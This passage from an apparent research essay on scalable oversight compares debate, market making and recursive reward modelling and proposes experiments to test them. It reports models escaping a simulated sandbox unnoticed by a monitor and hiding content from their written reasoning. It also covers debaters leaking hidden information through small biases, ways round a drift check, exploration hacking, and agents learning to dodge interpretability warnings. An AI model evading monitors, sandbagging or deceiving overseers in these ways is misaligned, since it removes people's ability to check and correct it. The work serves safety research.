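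A simpler case shows how a correct answer can carry extra information. A program searches a list at random until it finds a marked entry, and any marked entry is a correct answer. Three quarters of the marked entries are in either the first or the second half of the list, with equal probability. The search takes the same time on average either way, but an answer from the first half raises the probability that most marked entries are there from 1/2 to 3/4.

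For debate, Holland and colleagues use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human judgements are random. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the next bit of the calculation is 1, and a random draw with that probability sets the bit. If Bob thinks her report is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge then samples human judgements to check it. Because samples are never exact, the scheme has to tolerate small errors. Suppose Alice knows a hidden fact $Q$, which is 1 if true and −1 if false. She makes an honest estimate $\bar p_t$ and reports

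$$\hat p_t = \bar p_t + \Delta Q.$$

Let $K$ again measure how much errors in single steps can affect the result, and let $d$ be $150K$, rounded up. If the bias $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to object. Alice's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the calculation itself supports her. With $K = 1$, she can shift each report by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

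These small shifts add up. If $h$ is the initial uncertainty about $Q$, measured in bits, then over $T$ steps the transcript reveals an amount of information at least proportional to

$$h \cdot \min(1, \Delta^2 T).$$

At a bias of 1/2,400, $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 after 5.76 million steps. The proof assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%, because a nearly certain step leaves little room for a shift.

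No person would notice such a pattern in millions of steps, though a program might. The measure counts what the transcript contains, whether or not the judge understands it. The bridge example, in which an agent selects which true evidence to disclose, shows a greater risk to the officer, but the theorem doesn't measure that kind of disclosure.

On the grid, adversariality can conflict with limits on information access. Even if privacy rules hide individual records from the officer, two honest debaters may reveal information about those records, because an opponent who objects only to false claims has no reason to stop a true one that discloses too much. Anyone who later audits the transcript could also learn that information.

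As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a steady drift in Alice's reports. The judge looks at the last $W$ steps and rules against Alice if her reports deviate in one direction by an average of at least $1/(4d\sqrt{W})$. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose reports have a steady bias of $1/(d\sqrt W)$ or more wins at most once in 150 debates.

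The fix gives the judge much more work, because it may have to audit the whole window instead of one step. The agents' sampling work per step stays the same. The window must be longer than 256 steps before the guarantee covers any bias the original rules were sure to miss. A window of 25,600 steps covers biases a tenth as large, which makes the fastest leak outside the guarantee about a hundred times slower. Alice could also keep her average bias near zero by alternating its direction in a pattern the reader knows. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against steady biases, and they did not test language models.

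### Conflicts by cost

A longer critique has room for more evidence but also more manipulation, and a word limit like the one Kenton's team used restricts both. Tools could ease this conflict. If the officer can count the dropped records herself, the critic only has to tell her which two groups to compare.

Recursive schemes need more verdicts when a panel judges each debate. A panel of three would have to give 879 verdicts to settle the 293 debates in the example from Li and colleagues. If each member independently misjudges 1% of claims at random, a majority misjudges only about 0.03%. An honest agent's risk of losing at least one debate then falls from 95% with a single judge to 8%. If the members share the same blind spots, the panel triples the number of verdicts for little benefit.

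Splitting a task saves the judge more time if each part comes with only a little of the source material, but Ought's judges missed evidence scattered across a whole review when they worked this way. A helper can bring back the missing passages in a rebuttal, but the judge then has more to read.

### An extra power that weakens over time

Ritchey's empirical exclusions can disappear as technology improves, but new ones can appear. A judge may have the extra power to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. Reading the reasoning helps less if the model can do the work without writing it down.

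The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, describes the usual monitoring arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

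According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers a wider range of questions, puts GPT-5.5 at roughly three minutes and finds that the figure has doubled about once a year since 2019. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes almost three doublings, though the two tests use different questions.

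A full bus-pass analysis would take a person much longer than 40 minutes, so the agent would probably still write down some of its reasoning. But choosing a comparison group might take an expert only a few minutes, and the agent could make that choice without writing down any reasoning for the officer to read.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed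 in about 16% of all runs. The newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

The trend may continue as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and others at OpenAI, 2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without visible text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also give models more control over what their reasoning shows.

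Developers can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, without using labels or a monitor. This helped in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to get past a monitor. OpenAI also found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Neither method ensures that a model writes down reasoning it doesn't need to write.

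Other extra powers don't weaken in this way. The officer can rerun the code no matter how the agent arrived at it, and rewinding depends on control of the machine that runs the agent.

| Conflict | Choices involved | Kind | Firm or conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides and freedom to concede at the same time | Adversariality | Definition | Firm |
| Fixed procedure and an undivided task | Judge, decomposition | Definition | Firm |
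| Opponent and no judge beyond agreement | Judge, adversariality | Definition | Conditional on rewarding persuasion |
| Efficient judge, one untrusted agent and arbitrary black-box judgement | Judge, adversariality | Theorem | Firm |
| Deep recursion, sensitive arguments and few black-box judgements | Decomposition, adversariality | Theorem | Firm |
| Cooperation and protection from dishonest experts | Judge, adversariality | Incentive | Conditional on having no independent critic |
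| Agreement as evidence and copies that coordinate | Judge, adversariality | Incentive | Conditional on having no outside evidence |
| Weak judge questioning a lone persuader | Judge, adversariality | Incentive | Conditional on the judge and the questions |
| Debate and material withheld for privacy | Adversariality, information access | Incentive | Conditional on what the transcript may reveal |
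| Long critiques and resistance to manipulation | Adversariality, information access | Cost | Conditional on the judge's tools |
| Panel and recursion | Judge, decomposition | Cost | Conditional on the budget |
| Small pieces and scattered evidence | Decomposition, information access | Cost | Conditional on the rebuttals |
| Reliance on visible reasoning and models that need less of it | Judge, information access | Change over time | Conditional on how developers train models |

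## Combinations that appear untested, and how to test them

Excluding the two conflicts by definition, the grid has 159 combinations. The fourteen schemes in the earlier table occupy at most 19 of them, so about 140 are empty. Testing each empty combination with six training runs would take about 840 runs. Even if none of these combinations made a difference, about seven would appear to by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

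Many untested combinations are unpromising. For example, a panel might judge separate extracts of the bus-pass analysis with the help of two cooperating agents. The extracts could hide the missing movers, the agents could agree on a mistake, and each verdict would take three times the resources. Nobody has given a reason to think these weaknesses would cancel out.

A scheme can occupy a place on the grid without having been seriously tested. Four of the eight candidates in the table fill an empty place. The other four would add training, human judges or a dishonest agent to a known combination.

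| Candidate | Place on the grid | Evidence that it is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate with the sensitivity objection, trained with language models | Occupied by proofs | No test found as of December 2026 |
| Prover-estimator debate with counterarguments and cross-examination | Empty | The design itself is an open problem |
| Recursive reward modelling with a debate at each level | Empty | Unclear |
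| Critic rewarded for contradictions between rewound copies | Empty | No test found as of December 2026 |
| Market making trained on people's final beliefs | Occupied by looser versions | No test found as of December 2026 |
| Debate training with a diverse human panel as the source of reward | Occupied, but without training | Unclear |
| Disagreement resolution with a dishonest expert | Occupied, but with honest experts | Unclear |
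| Debate whose judge sees a readout of the agents' internals | Empty | Unclear |

"Unclear" means that none of the studies behind the fourteen schemes tried the candidate, but someone may have done so under another name.

### Criteria for choosing

A combination is a good candidate for testing only if there is a specific reason to expect an effect, such as a theorem that predicts one or a measured weakness that the combination should fix. Without such a reason, no result would count against the combination, because its supporters could always blame a failure on implementation details.

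The experimenters also need to know the right answers and keep them out of training, as Kenton and colleagues did with mathematics. But in their task, the judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, not on whether the reasoning was. If the critic exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer happened to be right, so debate saved less effort than it should have. A better task would have the judge rule on the disputed step itself.

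Judges should be weaker than the agents, but not too weak. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above some capability threshold, so a failure with one very weak judge is little evidence against the scheme.

The baseline should be something a lab would otherwise use, such as a plain critic, and both methods should get the same amount of compute, because opponents take a lot of compute to train. Kenton's team had to quarter the learning rate to keep training with a critic stable, and used only half of each batch to teach the model to solve problems.

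A cheap pilot should be possible. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on 52,500 debater messages, or roughly one cent per message. Leaving out the rebuttals would reduce this to 2,550 messages and about $24 per question. Arcadia regards success in such a pilot as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

### What happened when someone trained a recursive debate

The grid does not rule out training Li and colleagues' sensitivity scheme, in which the opponent may object that an argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims. The nearest experiment, in Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), used that scheme's predecessor, prover-estimator debate. Two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, served as prover and estimator on questions about long stories, and a much stronger model, such as GPT-5-mini, ruled on the last subclaim. Over 100 rounds, Guan and Hou trained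 the estimator to match those rulings and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and supporting correct answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve reliably, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

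Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The prover hardly changed during training, so the runs can't show how the incentives would affect an agent that did learn. The judge was also far stronger than the agents, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges that are weaker. The paper describes an ordinary recursive debate as a baseline but gives no results for it.

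For the next attempt, they sensibly advise starting with small claims that a program can check, making sure that the subclaims support the main claim, and only then beginning joint training.

### A worked factorial experiment

A factorial experiment varies two choices and runs every combination of them, which shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. For the sensitivity scheme, the choices could be whether the agent splits its claim once or twice and whether the opponent may object to sensitive arguments, with everything else fixed. The theory predicts that the choices interact, because each split makes a lie harder to find and the objection limits that added difficulty.

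A program writes questions about invented towns, and each question has two possible answers. Alice, the agent, picks an answer and defends it in one of two ways. She can give a chain of nine steps that must all hold, or she can name which of nine sources agree with her and rely on their being a majority. For the right answer, every step holds and at least six sources agree. For the wrong answer, exactly one step fails and at most three sources agree. Each step or source is itself a claim that Alice can defend in the same two ways.

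The judge, a small model, rules on a subclaim by reading a long file after one split, but needs only a short extract after two. The experimenters adjust the length of the texts until the judge is wrong 40% of the time when it reads files and 5% of the time when it reads extracts.

Bob, the opponent, is a short program that follows Li and colleagues' rule for picking a subclaim at random. This imitates an opponent who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In half the conditions, Bob also rejects any argument with a sensitivity above 3, which excludes the chain (9) and a majority of five sources (5) but allows a majority of six (3).

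Let $r$ be the chance that Bob's choices lead to a false claim, and $e$ the judge's error rate. A lying Alice loses with probability $r(1-e) + (1-r)e$, and an honest one with probability $e$. The penalty for lying is the difference,

$$r(1-2e).$$

| Splits | Can Bob object? | Alice's safest lie | $r$ | $e$ | Penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | One false step in nine | 1/9 | 40% | 2.2 points |
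| One | Yes | Three false sources in six | 1/2 | 40% | 10.0 points |
| Two | No | One false step in nine, twice | 1/81 | 5% | 1.1 points |
| Two | Yes | Three false sources in six, twice | 1/4 | 5% | 22.5 points |

A second split should halve the penalty without the objection (−1.1 points) but more than double it with the objection (+12.5 points). The experiment tests for this interaction, a difference of 13.6 points.

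The pilot involves no training. Alice argues for the right answer to each question in one debate and for the wrong answer in another. With 600 questions in each of the four conditions, or 4,800 debates, the pilot has just over an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 13.6 points. Alice would write about 7,200 messages, which would cost around $70 at Arcadia's rate, or more if the files are long.

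If the pilot succeeds, the experimenters train Alice in each condition, rewarding her only for winning. The main measure is her accuracy on 2,000 new questions after training. Results vary between training runs, so the sample size that matters is the number of runs. If the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is 3 percentage points, six runs per condition (24 in all) would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 7.5 points. Six more runs should train Alice against a plain critic with the same amount of compute.

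The experimenters should also track the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Kenton's team found that critics that didn't learn were no help, and Bob doesn't learn here. If Alice discovers wording that fools the judge, the correlation will fall even though Bob follows the rule perfectly. Another 500 questions should have correct answers backed by a valid chain but too few sources. They would show how many true conclusions the objection rules out, which was Barnes's concern about such schemes.

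The combination fails if a second split doesn't improve accuracy even with the objection, because the theorem's main guarantee would then not hold after training. If the plain critic does as well, the scheme may work, but there is little reason to use it. Success would still leave the hardest practical question open, because real analyses don't come with nine separate sources for every claim.

### The Alignment Project's open questions

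In prover-estimator debate, the scheme by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator only assigns probabilities. If Bob is the estimator and knows that the bus-pass analysis dropped the movers, he can lower a probability but can't say why. Neither larger models nor better training would remove this limitation. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of problems for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, includes the question of whether a better scheme could bring back counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

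No theorem among the known conflicts rules this out, but once Bob may argue, Alice can reply with a long argument that he can't refute. Cross-examination would limit a different kind of evasion. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* on the 2019 work with human debaters that produced the idea.

A rough first experiment could have Bob ask a separate copy of Alice what an ambiguous term means before he gives his probabilities, and allow him to add 50 words for the judge. The control would be prover-estimator debate without these additions. Half of the false claims would depend on an ambiguous term, such as "late applicants", and half would contain a flaw that neither agent can locate. The additions should help with the ambiguous claims. If they also lead the judge to accept more claims with hidden flaws, they would undo the scheme's main advantage.

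Several other questions on AISI's list concern the distance between the proofs and real arguments:

- Most real arguments have at least one fragile step, such as restating the question. The proofs assume that everyone knows the right answer to these steps. AISI suspects that a weaker kind of stability would be enough to rule out deliberate mistakes, as opposed to accidental ones.
- A debater may hold back its best answer so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One idea is to let debaters extend answers that are correct but incomplete.
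- Some questions have no answer that a debate can establish. AISI asks for a scheme that would at least return the model's honest best guess.
- When many answers are acceptable, a model can choose one that also serves a harmful purpose. Requiring the text to match a random code would narrow the choice, but the model could keep rewording the same answer until it matched.

AISI also asks how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, and whether an oversight scheme could settle that question. In the officer's case, a debate might address whether tax records and employment records share a source. Such a debate would be much narrower than one about the whole analysis, and the people who maintain the records could check the result.

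### Debate inside recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, a debate could replace each report that a helper gives the officer. Two copies of the helper would argue over whether an analysis is sound, and the officer would reward the agent according to her verdict. She would still see all the material, so only adversariality would change. Cost is the main obstacle.

Engels and colleagues only calculated how chains of debates would perform, but a small experiment could train a two-level chain. Agents at the first level would check tables, and the officer would use their checks to judge full analyses at the second. The experimenters would plant errors in the tables and compare debates with ordinary helper reports, using the same number of model messages and human verdicts for both.

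Suppose the debates at each level stop 90% of the errors that would mislead the officer. If the levels fail independently, both succeed 81% of the time. A much lower rate would mean that errors at the first level make the second less reliable, an effect Engels and colleagues could not measure. The combination would fail if debate improved the table checks but the agents trained at the second level wrote analyses no better than those of agents trained with ordinary reports.

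### Rewarding a critic for contradictions

A free critic could be combined with rewinding. The critic would question several copies of the agent, rewound to the same moment, and earn a reward when their answers contradict each other. A critic rewarded for persuading a judge learns to persuade, but a simple program can detect many contradictions, so this critic would gain little from aggressive language.

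In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger similarly suggested attaching a saved copy of the trader to each of its arguments. A later trader could question that copy, expose a lie and earn a large reward for changing the prediction. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a working questioner that extracts simple statements from a model's explanation, writes yes-or-no questions about them, and works out which answers would be consistent with the explanation. A checker then compares those answers with the model's actual ones. Training the critic and the agent on the result is untested.

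An experiment would compare this critic with one rewarded for winning, and with a third that questions the agent in one continuous session. The comparison with the third would show whether rewinding adds anything. Half of the wrong analyses should contain conflicting figures, and the other half should contain an error that runs through every table, like the missing movers. The critic will probably miss the second kind of error.

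During training, the critic might ask ambiguous questions to provoke trivial contradictions, so statisticians should rate a sample of the contradictions. The agent might learn to answer vaguely, so it should lose reward for refusing to give a definite answer. The idea fails if agents become more consistent but no more accurate, even on analyses whose figures conflict.

### People as the source of reward

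Market making needs human participants more than most schemes do, because its predictor is meant to forecast what a person will believe. Hubinger expected training to make the predictor better at this than an ordinary language model, and he called for experiments to check. Gho and colleagues came closest to running such an experiment, but they used no human participants and did not train the models. They also assumed both models acted in good faith and left deceptive traders for later work.

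Before training anything, experimenters should check whether people's beliefs after reading a trader's arguments are accurate enough to be worth predicting. One group would read an untrained trader's arguments on 100 questions with known answers, while another would question a single consultant. If the first group ends up less accurate, even a perfect predictor of its beliefs would mostly reproduce its mistakes.

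The full test might use 400 questions with five people per question, giving 2,000 final judgements, about four times as many human decisions as Carro and colleagues analysed. The trader's arguments change during training, so the experimenters would have to collect the judgements in batches. They would then compare the trained predictor with the original model on new questions and new people. The scheme would fail this test if training didn't improve the forecasts, if the estimates often kept moving after ten rounds, or if people's final beliefs became less accurate as the trader became more persuasive.

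Debate training with a human panel is meant to make it harder for agents to exploit one judge's weaknesses. Repeated votes from a single model, which Kenton's team used, can't correct errors the model makes every time. A diverse panel might correct those errors, although AISI warns that different people often share the same biases.

The correlation formula for market traders also applies to judges. Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, and three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. An experiment using 9,000 verdicts in each condition could compare 9,000 debates with one judge each, 3,000 debates with three similar judges, and 3,000 with three judges chosen for different expertise and views. Comparing the two kinds of panel would separate the effect of diversity from the effect of panel size.

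Win rates alone wouldn't show whether the agents were still learning to exploit the judges, because both sides can improve together. Kenton's team addressed this by having saved versions from different stages of training play each other. In this test, experimenters could also have new judges read debates from late in training, then compare the judges' verdicts with the known answers. If the agents fool the diverse panel as often as the similar one, diversity isn't worth adding. A panel of either kind isn't worth using if single judges do as well on the same budget.

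### One dishonest expert

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* claims that dishonesty would harm debate and disagreement resolution about equally, which is easy to test. The Chicago team itself suggests assigning positions in advance so that experimenters control who is right. Experimenters could also give the dishonest expert the instruction that Begin and colleagues gave their malicious traders.

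The experiment would run both schemes with two honest experts, then with one honest and one dishonest expert. If the Chicago team is right, dishonesty should lower accuracy by about the same amount in both schemes. About 800 questions per condition would give 80% power to detect a 10-point difference between the two drops in accuracy. If disagreement resolution loses at least 10 points more than debate, it shouldn't be used with agents that may lie. A follow-up could then test whether adding an independent critic to challenge any agreement restores the lost accuracy.

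Instructing a model to lie may not be enough to make it lie convincingly. Early in training, one of Kenton's agents admitted, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The agents also learned to ignore the instruction over about the first 20% of training. Experimenters should therefore remove transcripts that contain an admission and, if possible, repeat the test with an expert trained to mislead.

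### A judge who can see inside

A readout translates a model's internal activity into something a person can use, such as a short text or a warning that a statement may be a lie. Hubinger's proposal and the version of debate it drew on would give such tools to the agents, so that one could expose the other. The judge could also see the readout directly, which would add a power to debate that its rules don't prevent.

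Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that tools that turn a model's internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Suppose such a tool flags 80% of lies and 10% of honest statements, and one statement in ten is a lie. Out of 1,000 statements, it flags 80 lies and 90 honest statements. An officer who treated every flag as proof of a lie would be wrong more often than right, but she could use the flags to decide where to ask for more evidence.

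An experiment should give some judges no readout, some the real one, and some a readout taken from a different debate. The mismatched readout tests whether judges trust anything that looks technical. If judges follow it as readily as the real one, or if the real one doesn't make them more accurate, the readout isn't helping. The first trials should leave readouts out of the agents' reward, since an agent trained against one might learn to avoid warnings without becoming more honest.
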